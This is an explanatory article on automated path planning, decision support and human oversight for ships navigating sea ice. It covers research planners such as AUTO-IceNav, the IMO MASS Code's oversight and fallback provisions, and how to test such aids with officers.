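In ice management, support ships protect offshore oil platforms by breaking up or deflecting pack ice that drifts towards them. A crew may push the ice, sweep through it in lines or circles, or use propeller wash. The right method depends on the wind, the current and how soon the ice will arrive.

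*Designing a Cased Based Reasoning Decision Support System for Ice Management Operations* (Yazdanpanah, 2021), a thesis at Memorial University of Newfoundland, describes a program that gives advice based on experienced seafarers' methods. Yazdanpanah collected these through interviews and exercises in a bridge simulator. The program uses case-based reasoning. It stores each situation with what the seafarer did in it, and when a new situation arises, it finds a similar case and suggests the same technique.

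The program compares cases using features such as the ship's heading, its distance from the platform and its position relative to the area that needs clearing. It matches them with a decision tree, which is a series of checks. For example, it might check whether the ship is upstream of the platform, then whether it is close, and suggest pushing the ice if both are true. An officer can follow these steps more easily than the calculations of a neural network. The program does not steer, so the officer still has to carry out or refuse the suggestion.

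Such a tool could help officers with little experience in ice. Under the Canadian rules that Yazdanpanah cites, an ice navigator needs at least 50 days' service, 30 of them in Arctic waters. But an earlier simulator study found that experienced seafarers differed considerably in how well they cleared ice in an emergency exercise. A library of their decisions will contain weak solutions along with good ones unless someone also records and compares the results.

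A decision tree also gives an answer when the situation resembles none of the stored cases. A tree built only from cases with loose floes would still suggest a technique for ice under pressure. The display should therefore show the matching case and how it differs from the present situation. If the wind was 10 knots in the stored case and is now 35, the officer has a clear reason to doubt the advice.

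### How a local planner finds a path

A local planner chooses a path among individual floes. The University of Waterloo and the National Research Council Canada (NRC) developed one for ships that can withstand some ice but are not icebreakers. *Real-Time Navigation for Autonomous Surface Vehicles In Ice-Covered Waters* (de Schaetzen, Botros and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, and *AUTO-IceNav* (de Schaetzen, Botros and colleagues, 2024) extended it. Earlier planners mostly looked for collision-free paths, which may not exist in dense ice. AUTO-IceNav allows collisions and plans paths to keep them mild.

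The program first needs an overhead map of the floes, which could come from a drone or from sensors on the ship. The program outlines each floe and calculates its mass from its area, thickness and density. Shipboard sensors typically cover the next 200 to 1,000 metres, which the ship crosses in 100 to 500 seconds at 2 metres per second (about 4 knots).

The program then builds possible paths from a set of short moves joined end to end. Each move consists of straight lines and arcs no tighter than the ship can turn. In the 2023 version, the program chose from 15 or 19 moves at each step, depending on the ship's heading. It uses A*, an algorithm related to Dijkstra's, to search for the sequence with the lowest total penalty. A* adds a minimum estimate of the remaining penalty to each partial path's total, so it spends less time on paths that lead away from the goal.

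The cost of a path combines its length and its collisions:

J = L + α × C

L is the length, C the total collision cost and α a weight that sets how far the ship should go out of its way to avoid ice. To find C, the program divides the map into small cells and adds up the costs of those the hull will pass over. Open water costs nothing. A cell covered by ice costs

U² × [m × M × (m + 2M) / (2 × (m + M)²)] × (1 − d²/r²) × c^β

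U is the ship's speed, M its mass and m the mass of the floe. The distance from the cell to the floe's centre is d, and r is the radius of a circle around the floe. Apart from its last factor, the formula estimates the kinetic energy that the ship would lose in the collision. The last factor raises the cost where the local ice concentration c is high, since floes may then push against others. The value of β depends on the hull.

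For an 8,000-tonne ship, leaving out the factor for concentration, the formula gives these energy losses:

| Collision | Speed | Energy lost |
|---|---|---|
| 100-tonne floe, head-on | 2 m/s | 393 kJ |
| 100-tonne floe, 80% of the way from its centre to its edge | 2 m/s | 141 kJ |
| 50-tonne floe, head-on | 2 m/s | 198 kJ |
| 100-tonne floe, head-on | 4 m/s | 1,570 kJ |

A glancing blow against a floe adds less to C than a head-on collision with a floe half its size. Because C adds up values from many cells, it is useful for ranking paths but does not predict the energy lost along them.

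The 2024 version adds a step that adjusts the whole path to lower its cost, since paths made from fixed moves often weave. The ship then follows the first part of the path while the program takes a new image and plans again, which it did about once a second in the 2023 tank trials. Each plan treats the floes as stationary, so frequent replanning has to correct for the ice the ship pushes aside.

De Schaetzen and colleagues corrected the energy formula between the two papers and described the error as small, but it affects how paths are ranked. For floes much lighter than the ship, doubling a floe's mass roughly quadrupled its penalty in the 2023 formula and roughly doubles it in the corrected one. The earlier version therefore took larger detours around big floes relative to small ones, and someone watching it avoid big floes would have had little reason to suspect a mistake.

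The formula also underestimates the danger of growlers. Suppose a growler shows 10 square metres above the water and the program assumes that all ice is 1 metre thick. The program will calculate a mass of about 9 tonnes, although the hidden part may be much deeper, and the formula has no term for the hardness of glacier ice. Given a choice between this growler and a 100-tonne floe of softer ice, a planner would probably steer into the growler. The program therefore has to detect growlers, recognise them as glacier ice and keep clear of them.

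### How AUTO-IceNav performed

De Schaetzen and colleagues simulated a supply ship crossing 400 ice fields, each 1,000 metres long and 200 metres wide. They compared AUTO-IceNav with a ship that went straight ahead and with an older planner, Skeleton, which looks for the shortest path through open water. The speed was fixed at 2 metres per second. The figures are averages for each crossing:

| Ice concentration | Ship's energy loss in collisions: straight | Skeleton | AUTO-IceNav | Crossings in which AUTO-IceNav had the lowest forces |
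|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 MJ | 37 MJ | 22 MJ | 89% |
| 30% | 125 MJ | 82 MJ | 41 MJ | 89% |
| 40% | 147 MJ | 102 MJ | 63 MJ | 74% |
| 50% | 167 MJ | 128 MJ | 93 MJ | 68% |

The last column shows the number of crossings in which both the average and the maximum impact force were lower than with the other two methods. AUTO-IceNav reduced the average force by 27% and the maximum by 64% compared with Skeleton, and took only 2% longer than going straight. In 50% ice, however, it used as much total energy as the straight course, so the gentler collisions no longer saved fuel.

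The advantage shrank as the ice became denser, and the simulator could not represent the pressure that builds up in close pack ice. The tests therefore did not cover the conditions in which ships most often become beset. They also left out the choice of speed.

The forces are useful for comparing the methods but not for judging whether a hull would survive. On the straight course in 20% ice, the average maximum force was more than a million kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 100,000 tonnes. De Schaetzen and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator may exaggerate some impacts because it treats the ship and ice as perfectly rigid. They did not validate the simulator against real-world data.

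They also ran 60 trials with a 1:45 scale model in an NRC basin in St. John's, Newfoundland. About 300 plastic floes covered 30% of the channel, and a ceiling camera mapped them. The researchers estimated the work the model did in pushing the floes, after rating each starting position as easy, medium or hard without knowing which method had been used:

| Difficulty | Straight | Skeleton | AUTO-IceNav |
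|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.28 J | 0.75 J | 0.20 J |
| Medium | 0.44 J | 0.59 J | 0.21 J |
| Hard | 0.85 J | 0.64 J | 0.33 J |

The improvement is large, although the easy group included only three Skeleton trials. Crossings were also 11% to 15% slower than on the straight course, a larger delay than in the simulation. The plastic floes were too light to test fuel use or damage.

The earlier version had crossed a 76-metre NRC ice tank in eight trials. De Schaetzen and colleagues call these the first successful autonomous runs along the tank's full length. The trials used real ice, but the paper describes how the model behaved and gives no measured comparison with other methods.

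None of these tests compared the planner with a person. The planner did better than simple rules such as keeping a straight course, but a competent officer would also steer around the largest floes. The tests therefore don't establish whether the planner would do better than a third mate with a good view from the bridge.

### Predicting how the floes will move

A planner that treats floes as stationary can choose a gap that closes as soon as the ship pushes the first floe. *Autonomous Navigation in Ice-Covered Waters with Learned Predictions on Ship-Ice Interactions* (Zhong, Potenza and Smith, 2024) describes a neural network trained to predict how the ship will move the ice. The network receives a map of the nearby ice, the outline of the ship and the area that the ship will sweep during its next short move. It returns a predicted map of the ice after that move. The planner gives this map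 back to the network to predict the effect of the following move, and repeats the process along the path.

The training data came from simulated ships steering at random, with two million examples for each of four ice concentrations. The researchers penalised the network during training when the total area of ice changed, since pushing a floe should not make it grow or vanish.

The planner penalizes each move by how much the predicted map differs from the one before it, so it favors paths that disturb little ice. In simulation, this measure correlated at 0.95 with the total impulse of the collisions but at only 0.77 with the ship's loss of kinetic energy. It is therefore a better guide to how much ice the ship moves than to how hard the ship hits it.

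Predicting movement also makes the search harder. Pushing a floe aside may take more effort at first but open an easier path beyond it. A* keeps only the best route it has found to each position, so it can discard one that would have been better overall. Zhong and colleagues proved a limit on how much worse the result can be, but the proof assumes perfect predictions.

In 3,200 simulated trials, the predictive planner had the mildest collisions at every ice concentration from 20% to 50%. The 2023 planner did nearly as well in the lighter ice, but lost much of its advantage over a straight course at 40% and 50%. The predictive planner kept its advantage, and its paths were not much longer.

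In a physical test, the researchers drove a small wheeled robot among foam boards on a dry floor. Over 480 trials, the predictive planner did the least pushing at 20%, 30% and 40% concentration. At 40% it took longer paths, probably because the predictions were less accurate. The dry floor had no current or waves, and the prediction model also leaves out wind. Real floes can move without the ship touching them, so a planner trained this way could choose a route through a gap that the wind is closing.

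### Newer work and full-size ships

Zhong, Caro and colleagues (2025) later published *Bench-NPIN*, a set of simulated tasks that includes steering through ice. The set makes it easier to compare path planners with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to steer by trial and error. The program gains points for heading towards the goal and reaching it, and loses points for collisions. *Bench-Push* (2025) models the ice task at the scale of a real ship, with ice fields supplied by marine specialists, but its ice concentrations still go no higher than 50%.

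The scoring needs care at that scale. *Bench-NPIN* measures how little the ship disturbs the ice:

effort score = (ship's mass × distance) / (ship's mass × distance + sum of each floe's mass × distance)

If an 8,000-tonne ship travels 1,000 metres and pushes a 100-tonne floe for 50 metres, it scores 0.999 out of 1. A gentle push and a damaging blow would score the same if they moved the floe equally far. A program could score well on this measure even if the ship hit ice too hard, so a test of ship safety also needs to measure the maximum force.

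The published trials of the Waterloo planners used simulated ships, scale models and the wheeled robot. The evidence from full-size ships concerns sensing: hull vibrations recorded on an icebreaker, drift estimates from marine radar and floe sizes from daylight images. Such sensing is useful in a steering system, but it does not show that the system can take a ship safely through ice.

If an automated system replanned the ship's path once a second, the officer supervising it could not approve every path. The officer could set limits in advance, such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance from large floes, and watch whether the system kept to them. The display should outline detected floes on the camera view, so that ice the system has missed stands out. It should also show when the planner keeps switching between paths, because a ship that wavers between passing left and right of a floe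 may hit it head-on. De Schaetzen and colleagues saw this switching when several paths had similar scores, and reduced it by requiring a minimum improvement before the planner changed paths.

The map is likely to be the hardest part to transfer to a real ship. De Schaetzen and colleagues found that the floe outlines were noisy even with a ceiling camera above a well-lit basin, and they suggest giving future planners a measure of uncertainty for each floe. A camera on the bridge films the ice at a shallow angle, so near floes hide those behind them. It also has to work in the waves, fog and darkness that conceal growlers.

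## Dividing control between crew, system and shore

When software steers a ship for part of an ice passage, the crew need to settle beforehand who takes over, when, and with how much warning. The MASS Code, which IMO (2026) adopted in May 2026, has a format for recording this. The Code is not yet mandatory, but its oversight duties are specific enough to assess against the conditions of ice navigation.

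### Which ships the Code covers

The Code applies to a cargo ship if the ship has systems that allow autonomous or remote operation and its flag state considers the other safety rules impracticable or insufficient for it. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) gives the minimum size as 500 gross tonnage, though IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ships as far as practicable.

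A ship is a MASS if autonomous or remotely operated technology augments or replaces work that the crew would otherwise do. Enhanced automation alone does not meet this test, so a planner that proposes a route for an officer to approve and steer leaves a ship outside the Code. Programs that watch for ice are harder to classify, because the Code counts acquiring and analysing information as control actions, along with deciding and acting. A detector that gives the lookout extra warnings probably does not bring a ship under the Code. If the owner removes the lookout because of the detector, however, the software has replaced a crew function, and the flag state has good reason to apply the Code.

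An officer who accepts every proposed course unchecked does not bring the ship under the Code, because the Code's application depends on how the makers designed and verified the function. The owner can still adopt the oversight duties voluntarily.

The Code covers only cargo ships, so it doesn't apply to cruise ships. An expedition ship with 200 passengers could carry the same steering software as a bulk carrier and need no MASS certificate, although other international safety rules would still apply. The Code also excludes government-owned or government-operated ships used only for non-commercial service, which is most of the work of state icebreakers. An icebreaker that its government also hires out commercially may not qualify for this exclusion. The Code could therefore apply to a cargo ship but not to the icebreaker in the same convoy.

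The Code has no provisions on ice or polar waters, but it supplements the existing conventions, so a MASS in the Arctic still has to comply with the Polar Code. The Code includes a template for a Concept of Operations, the document that describes how people and software will run the ship. The template's suggested environmental limits include wind, sea state, visibility, water depth, daylight and current, but not ice, so whoever fills it in for a polar ship has to add ice.

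The non-mandatory Code took effect on 1 July 2026. IMO expects a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, to enter into force on 1 January 2032 (*New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). Before then, governments will submit data on how the Code works during an "experience-building phase". IMO's Maritime Safety Committee will take up the framework for this phase at its next session, scheduled for 14 to 18 December (*112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026). The U.S. Coast Guard expects the committee to finalise the framework then, but IMO lists only the re-establishment of a working group to develop it. Shipping Australia, an industry body, says the Code is untested in practice. A shipowner with experience in ice could use this phase to point out what the template leaves out.

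### Writing down the limits

The first thing to write is the operational envelope, which describes what the ship can do under autonomous or remote operation and its limits. Each system also has its own operational design domain, the range of conditions in which that system works as intended. If fog blocks the cameras' view, for example, the steering software may be outside its design domain, but the ship can remain within its envelope if an officer takes the helm and slows down. The Code calls this a degraded state. The ship enters a fallback state only when the ship as a whole can no longer stay within its envelope. If the fallback fails too, the crew or the remote operators turn to a contingency plan.

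Consider a PC7 cargo ship with a normal crew, software that can steer among floes, and an ice adviser in a remote operations centre. The limits for automated steering might look like this:

| Condition | Example limit | Who or what detects a breach |
|---|---|---|
| POLARIS score | RIO of 0 or more | Program, using ice data that the officer can correct |
| Ice concentration | 5/10 or less | Cameras and ice radar, with the officer checking by eye |
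| Detection distance | Small ice detectable at 1,000 metres | Officer, from the range at which small objects appear |
| Ice pressure | None | Officer, from signs such as the track closing astern |
| Glacier ice | None within the distance set in the ship's manual | Officer and radar, which may both miss a growler |
| Depth | Surveyed water on both sides of the track | Electronic chart and echo sounder |

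An owner would have to derive the actual values from the ship and its trials. The limit is 5/10 here because the published simulations of the Waterloo planners went no higher than 50% ice concentration.

The last column is the hardest to fill in. Under the Code, an autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is still within its design domain. A program can compare a wind reading with a limit, but no instrument on an ordinary ship measures ice pressure directly, so a limit of "no pressure" works only if someone is watching for it. An owner who wants no officer on the bridge needs a substitute that the software can measure, such as a drop in speed at unchanged power. Speed would also drop in thicker ice without pressure, which would cause some unnecessary handovers, and the drop appears only after the ice has begun to grip the hull.

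The ship's other documents can narrow the envelope further. If the Polar Water Operational Manual forbids entering ice in darkness, the envelope must exclude it, however well the thermal camera works.

### Assigning each part of the passage

The record attached to a MASS certificate has a table for the modes of operation in each phase of a voyage. For every function it asks who or what performs it, who supervises, and where they are. The criteria for changing from one mode to another go in the Concept of Operations. For steering, the example ship's entries could be:

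| Phase | Who steers | Who supervises | When to change mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open water, no ice expected | Software | Officer of the watch | Two hours before the charted ice edge, or at the first ice or fog |
| Approach and entry | Officer | Master, on the bridge | When the master has compared the ice with the chart |
| Open pack within the limits | Software, at 6 knots or less | Officer with no other task | When conditions approach any limit |
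| Close pack, pressure or nearby glacier ice | Officer | Master, with the ice navigator | When the ship has been back within the limits for 30 minutes |
| Behind an icebreaker | Officer | Master | When the escort ends |

The first change comes two hours early because a handover is easiest when little is happening. The 30-minute wait in the fourth row keeps control from passing back and forth as the ship crosses alternating bands of heavy and light ice. Every change takes some of the officer's attention, and a crew that changed modes ten times in a watch could lose track of who was steering.

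The table omits the adviser ashore because the adviser does not supervise the steering. The Code allows only one location to have control at a time and requires a clear indication of which one, both on board and ashore. If the adviser could also move the rudder, the officer might wait for the adviser to act. The Code also requires the master to be on board whenever crew or other people are, so command of this ship stays on its bridge.

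An escort needs an extra line of communication, because the icebreaker's captain has to know who is steering the cargo ship and be able to speak to that person directly. If the cargo ship is following 400 metres behind at 8 knots and the icebreaker stops dead in a ridge, the cargo ship reaches it in 97 seconds. The captain also needs to know the cargo ship's fallback state, because a ship that stops on its own in the broken track may be beset before the icebreaker can turn around.

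### What the oversight duties require

Under the Code, the onboard crew and remote operators who manage the ship's operation have duties to understand, verify and intervene. Those in charge should always be prepared to take over from an autonomous function and should have "ample time and sufficient information" to do so. A navigation provision also requires a simple, immediate override that is independent of the system it controls.

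When the software turns the ship, the bridge display should mark the object that caused the turn, so that the officer can see the reason for it. Suppose the ship swings to port to avoid a growler that the officer has not noticed. If the display shows only the new heading, the officer may see open water to starboard, override the software, and steer towards the growler.

To verify the turn, the officer has to look outside or at the raw radar picture, not just at the software's map. The officer also needs to see when the system last updated that map, because a display that has stopped updating looks the same as a calm stretch of ice.

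A button in the planning software does not meet the independence requirement as the only override, because a crash could disable both. A wheel or joystick with its own connection to the steering gear would meet it. Once the officer has moved either one, the software must not resume steering until someone hands control back. The officer may take over mid-turn, with the rudder hard over and the stern swinging towards a floe, so the rudder angle and rate of turn must be visible beside these controls.

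### How much time is ample

An officer can take control immediately but needs time to understand the situation. The Code gives no figure for ample time, so the designer has to work one out. A ship at 12 knots reaches ice seen 1,000 metres ahead in 162 seconds. If the officer needs 60 seconds to understand the situation and the ship needs 90 to turn clear, 12 seconds are left. At 6 knots, the ship takes 324 seconds to reach the ice, which would leave 174 seconds if the officer and ship still needed 150 in total.

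That second figure is too generous, because a slower ship also turns more slowly. A turning circle stays roughly the same size at different speeds, so halving the speed could double the turning time to 180 seconds. The following table uses that assumption:

| Case | Speed | Time to the ice | Delay before the alert | Understanding | Turning | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer already watching | 12 knots | 162 s | 0 s | 60 s | 90 s | 12 s |
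| Officer already watching | 6 knots | 324 s | 0 s | 60 s | 180 s | 84 s |
| Software tries for 40 seconds before alerting | 12 knots | 162 s | 40 s | 60 s | 90 s | −28 s |
| Remote operator | 12 knots | 162 s | 5 s | 120 s | 90 s | −53 s |
| Remote operator | 6 knots | 324 s | 5 s | 120 s | 180 s | 19 s |

The times for people and software are all illustrative, and a real ship would need measured ones. But the third row describes a plausible design fault. A program that looks for its own solution first, and calls the officer only when it finds none, leaves the officer less time to respond. It should alert the officer as soon as it detects the ice, while it keeps working on a path. This is consistent with the Code, whose examples of alerts include a critical system that "is about to exceed" its design domain.

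Twelve seconds is a small margin, and an officer who spends 15 seconds finishing a radio call has already used it up. When fog or rough seas hide a growler until it is half a nautical mile away, a ship at 12 knots reaches it in 150 seconds, which leaves no margin.

The time available also limits who can serve as the backup. A master asleep in a cabin might need five minutes to reach the bridge and understand the ice conditions. At 12 knots the ship would cover 1.0 nautical mile in that time, nearly twice the distance to ice detected at 1,000 metres. The master can take over when the ship is an hour from a charted ice edge, but a hazard at 1,000 metres has to go to someone already on watch and looking ahead.

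### When stopping is the wrong fallback

Stopping after a failure can start an emergency in pack ice, because the ship may become beset and drift with the ice. In some open waters, stopping is the obvious response, as it is for many machines. It is also a good response among growlers in open water, since hitting one at a lower speed does less damage.

Under the Code's definitions, a fallback response includes entering the fallback state, staying in it safely and eventually recovering from it, and the fallback state should keep the ship's situation from deteriorating further. Stopping in closing ice may not meet these definitions. The ship may be unable to recover without an icebreaker, and if a shoal lies downwind, its situation gets worse the longer it stays stopped.

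The Code also requires that anchoring equipment can work autonomously or remotely during a fallback state. This is useful in ice-free water, but in moving pack ice, floes push against the hull and can drag the anchor or break the chain, so dropping the anchor automatically could create a second problem.

A simple calculation shows where a ship can afford to stop:

least distance to a danger downdrift = drift speed × (time until help arrives + reserve)

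With a 25-knot wind, the pack drifts at about half a knot. If an icebreaker is 10 hours away and the master wants 2 hours in reserve, the ship needs 0.5 × 12 = 6 nautical miles of safe water downdrift. If the wind rises to 40 knots, the drift increases to 0.8 knots and the distance to 9.6 miles. A position that was acceptable in the morning may be unsafe by the afternoon, even though the ship has not moved relative to the ice. Software could shade the water where stopping is unsafe and redraw it with each forecast. Currents can change the drift, so the shaded area should include an extra margin.

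The MASS certificate record has a table for fallback states, with columns for the conditions of entry and the response. Here are drafts for two situations, each with a contingency plan:

| | Pressure building in the pack | Position lost near a shoal |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions of entry | The track closes behind the ship, or its speed drops by a quarter at unchanged power | The satellite signal fails, or the satellite position and a radar fix differ by more than 0.2 nautical miles |
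| Fallback response | Alert the officer. Keep moving slowly towards the exit marked on the plan. Do not ram or back. | Alert the officer. Stop following the route. Steer slowly on a stored heading towards deep, surveyed water, and avoid ice by radar and camera. |
| Contingency plan | Call an icebreaker. If the ship must stop, stop where it has enough safe water downdrift. | Fix the position by radar from charted land. Stop only if the ship has enough safe water downdrift, and anchor only in ice-free water. |

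The response to ice pressure has to begin early, because a ship should not try to force a passage through ice that is already tight. The ship also needs an open exit. A lead that the master marked six hours ago may have drifted 3 miles or closed, so the officer should confirm the exit every hour or so. If nobody can confirm one, the ship has no fallback if pressure builds, and it is sensible to turn back before going further in.

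In the other draft, the heading is stored in advance because the chart display is unreliable when the ship's position is unreliable. Each leg needs its own heading because the shoal may lie in a different direction. This response does not use satellite positioning, whereas the first draft relies on it to reach an exit position on the chart. This matters because the Code may require more than one independent fallback state, depending on the risk assessment, and two responses that rely on the same satellite signal are not independent.

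If the officer is on the bridge, both drafts in effect keep the ship safe for a minute or two until they take over. On a ship with no crew, the software may have to do this for hours, and besetting would be far harder to deal with because nobody would be aboard to inspect the hull, clear a blocked water intake or pass a towline to the icebreaker.

### Supervising from shore

Control from shore depends on the data link, which is harder to maintain through geostationary satellites in polar waters. A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator. For a ship at 75°N, it is at most about 6° above the horizon, where a headland or the ship's own superstructure can block the signal. North of about 81°, it is below the horizon. Networks of satellites in lower orbits can cover the poles, but an owner has to show that the coverage is good enough on the actual route, because the Code makes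 coverage part of the operational envelope.

The link should also keep its full capacity after any single failure. A second antenna may not be enough, because freezing spray can coat both in the same storm. The risk assessment has to cover foreseeable events that affect more than one system at once, so the second link needs to differ enough from the first that one event is unlikely to disable both. Using a different satellite network helps, but not much if both antennas are on the same icy mast.

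A weak link can mislead because images still arrive, but too late to show the ship's current surroundings. If capacity falls to 100 kilobits a second, a 5-megabyte camera image takes 400 seconds to send. At 6 knots the ship travels more than 1,200 metres in that time, past any ice that the camera showed at 1,000 metres. The Code calls for data to be prioritised in a predefined order when capacity drops. In ice, the ship should send position, heading, speed and a small outline of detected floes before full images, and each item should include the time of measurement.

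How soon a lost link should trigger a fallback depends on what the people ashore are doing. If they are only advising on tomorrow's route, an hour without contact may not matter. If an operator ashore is supervising the steering among floes at 6 knots, the ship travels 185 metres without that supervision for every minute the link is down. If that operator is the only human supervisor, the ship should slow down at the first sign of delay and enter its fallback state within seconds of losing the link.

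Some information from the ship never reaches the shore. According to Aalto University, experienced icebreaker captains notice the sound of ice against the hull, a change in vibration or a sudden shift of wind. Microphones and accelerometers could send some of this to a remote operations centre, but the operator would have to learn to interpret it through a speaker and a screen. Until this is tested, a remote operator should be assumed to need more time than an officer on the bridge to understand the ice.

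The Code permits a remote operations centre to run several ships. Each ship needs its own document on safe manning, and the centre needs a plan that covers the watches for all of them. Suppose one operator supervises three ships, each of which needs full attention 10% of the time. If these periods were independent, two or more ships would need attention at once 2.8% of the time. But ships in the same ice field meet the same gale, so the figure could approach 10%. A centre that staffs its watches for average conditions would be most short-staffed when most of its ships are in trouble. In ice, one operator for each ship under remote control is a safer starting point.

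Transfers of command also need time. Several masters may be responsible for a MASS during one voyage, but only one at a time, and whoever takes over, whether within a remote operations centre or between centres, must first become familiar with the ship and its situation. If a shift is due to change while the ship is in a narrow lead, the outgoing master should hand over beforehand in open water or stay until the ship is through.

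### When satellite positioning fails

Interference takes two forms. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, so the receiver loses its position and normally raises an alarm. Spoofing replaces them with false signals, so the receiver keeps showing a position, but the wrong one.

Slow spoofing can be hard to recognise in ice because the ship also drifts with the pack. A false signal that moves the displayed position at half a knot looks like wind drift, but after four hours the ship would be 2 nautical miles from where the chart shows it. The officer needs a reference that doesn't depend on satellites, such as the radar range and bearing of charted land, or the depth where the survey is good enough. Neither may be available far from land in poorly surveyed water, which is one more reason to keep an automated ship out of such places if it would have to pass close to shoals.

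Software that steers around floes can still work when the ship loses its position fix, because radar and cameras can still show where the ice is relative to the ship. Route following and grounding alarms fail because they need a position on the chart. The danger is that floe avoidance keeps working smoothly after these functions have failed, so the ship avoids each floe while heading for a shoal. The mode table should therefore treat the two kinds of function separately, and the bridge display should show which has stopped.

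Other instruments may fail along with the satellite position. A gyrocompass becomes less accurate close to the poles, so a ship may use a satellite compass instead. Jamming would then remove the ship's heading as well as its position, and the stored heading in the second fallback would be useless unless the ship kept a separate compass running. Radar measurements of ice drift also use the ship's satellite position, so a false position gives a false drift and therefore a wrong estimate of where the ship can safely stop.

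### How far to automate

There are good arguments for keeping ice navigators in command. An Aalto University essay points out that severe ice events are rare, so there may be too few records to train a reliable model for the conditions that matter most. An experienced captain may also find a less obvious route around a pressure zone, or organise a convoy, in circumstances that no data set covers. The essay favours tools that support people rather than full autonomy, and it was written by someone with experience of such software, who has helped develop models that predict the need for icebreaker assistance.

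The same essay contains much of the case for more automation. Captains' decisions vary with their experience and tolerance of risk, and their intuition can be too cautious or too confident. Software applies the same criteria at any hour and can search thousands of past voyages for patterns. Requiring an expert in command also does little for a ship that cannot find one, and an officer with one season of experience in ice may do better with automated help than alone.

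Industry opinion seems to have moved from early ideas of fully unmanned ships towards supervised, autonomous and remotely supported operation that still relies on people, as Kei (2026) describes in *MASS Momentum*. Kei is a vice president of ABS, a classification society that certifies ships and has a commercial interest in the subject. But the description fits the Code, which starts from the premise that operating a ship without any human interaction has limits.

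Supervision relies on skills that automation gives people fewer chances to practise. If a ship spends 100 days a year in ice and software steers for 95 of them, the officers will steer only on the five worst days. Canada requires ice navigators to have 50 days' service but counts time on board, so an officer on this ship could qualify after two or three days at the helm. A more automated ship may therefore need stricter training than an ordinary one. The Code requires watchkeeping duties that maintain attentiveness, and steering by hand for part of each easy passage would do this while also giving officers practice. The ship would lose some of the gentler steering that the software might provide, but the benefits seem to justify that loss.

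Aalto University wants decision support systems to learn continuously from their users and from changing ice, but under the Code, owners should re-evaluate the Concept of Operations whenever the software changes. A steering program that adjusted itself daily would need a new evaluation each time, and the officer supervising it could no longer rely on past experience of how it behaves. Developers can instead collect feedback all winter and release the changes once, before the next season, with time for the crew to learn them.

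The evidence favours dividing control by task. Software can reasonably keep a continuous watch for ice and steer in open water, where an officer has time to correct it. An experienced navigator should still decide whether to enter the ice, respond to pressure and handle the ship behind an icebreaker, because mistakes there are serious and hard to reverse, and no published trial has shown a full-size ship steering itself through such ice. Automated steering in open pack, an intermediate case, could become reasonable once it has been compared with competent officers on real ships, at speeds that leave the supervising officer more than 12 seconds to spare.

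## Testing the system with its crew

An accurate ice chart or a well-planned path helps a crewed ship only if the officer uses it well. The officer may reject good advice, accept bad advice, or take so long checking it that the ship reaches the ice before the check is finished. Researchers therefore have to test the software with the people who will use it, and few have done so in ice.

### Why accurate software can lead to worse decisions

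Suppose an officer has to decide many times in a season whether to enter a lead, and a program recommends yes or no. The program is right 95% of the time, and the officer alone would be right 90% of the time. Together, their share of correct decisions is

correct decisions = 0.95 × (1 − r) + 0.05 × c

Here r is the share of good advice that the officer rejects, and c is the share of bad advice that the officer catches.

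| Officer | Good advice rejected | Bad advice caught | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 95.0% |
| Rejects advice selectively | 2% | 50% | 95.6% |
| Rejects advice too readily | 10% | 50% | 88.0% |

The last officer does worse with the program than without it. An officer who catches half of the bad advice has to reject less than 2.6% of the good advice to do better than one who accepts everything. But refusing a safe lead may delay the ship by an hour, while entering one that is closing may leave it beset for days, so a test should count the two kinds of mistake separately.

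The layout of the controls can also cause errors. Soper (2022), in *An Investigation of the Influence of a Decision Support System on Simulated*, cites the collision of the US Navy ship John S. McCain. American investigators found that overreliance on touch-screen throttle controls had probably caused the crew to lose awareness of the situation. The Navy then announced that it would return to physical controls. Testing whether the throttles responded to the screen would not have revealed this problem.

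### What a fair test needs

The test needs a comparison group that does the same task without the aid. Researchers should assign officers to the groups at random, since the more capable officers might otherwise end up in one group. If few officers are available, each can do the task both with and without the aid, in different but equally difficult ice. The order should vary between officers.

The test conditions also have to be difficult. Most competent officers will do well in daylight and loose floes, which leaves the aid little room to help or mislead them. A realistic test includes drift, fog, darkness and ice that closes up under pressure.

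Good software may make no serious mistake during a few hours of testing, so researchers have to insert some errors into its advice. Officers without the aid should navigate the same ice, because some of them will make the wrong decision anyway. Suppose the aid recommends a lead that has closed since the satellite image was taken, and 12 of 40 officers follow the advice. If 4 of 40 officers without the aid also enter the lead, the bad advice misled about 8 of the 40 who had it, or 20%. Without the comparison group, researchers would have attributed all 12 wrong decisions to the aid.

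Outcomes should include the greatest impact force, the closest distance to glacier ice, and the time spent stuck. To measure reliance, researchers can record how often officers accept good and bad advice. They can measure workload by asking the officers to rate it, or by timing their replies to radio calls during a manoeuvre. Workload matters because an aid that improves the ship's path but leaves the officer too busy to answer an icebreaker may not make the passage safer.

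### Ice-management advice in a simulator

Researchers at Memorial University of Newfoundland and the NRC have tested advice on ice management with users. NRC's *Benchmarking a decision-support System for ship operations in pack ice* outlines the plan to give people on-screen advice and compare their results with earlier results obtained without it. Soper ran the experiment using the program that Yazdanpanah built from seafarers' recorded manoeuvres.

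The participants were 12 nautical science cadets and 6 students from other programmes. None had operated a ship in sea ice. They practised with the controls and learned how the aid worked, but received no training in ice management. Each then handled a simulated 75-metre supply ship for 30 minutes, trying to keep drifting pack ice away from an oil production vessel and especially from the water below its lifeboat. Half worked in an ice concentration of 4/10 and half in 7/10. When they asked for help, a laptop showed a six-second replay of an earlier run that matched their approach, along with written instructions and a recommended heading and speed.

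The comparison groups came from two earlier experiments in the same simulator. Veitch (2018), in *Influence of Bridge Officer Experience on Ice Management Effectiveness*, tested 36 people. They were cadets and seafarers, and the seafarers had an average of 20 years' experience. Thistle (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Effects of Simulator Training on Ice Management Performance*, gave cadets one or two training sessions before the test. Soper's results include these group averages:

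| Group | Ice cleared, 4/10 ice | Ice cleared, 7/10 ice | Lifeboat area clear, 4/10 ice | Lifeboat area clear, 7/10 ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets without the aid | 1.10 | 1.87 | 586 s | 407 s |
| Novices with the aid | 1.75 | 1.76 | 530 s | 461 s |
| Cadets with one training session | 2.23 | 2.48 | 735 s | 567 s |
| Cadets with two training sessions | 2.10 | 2.95 | 547 s | 743 s |
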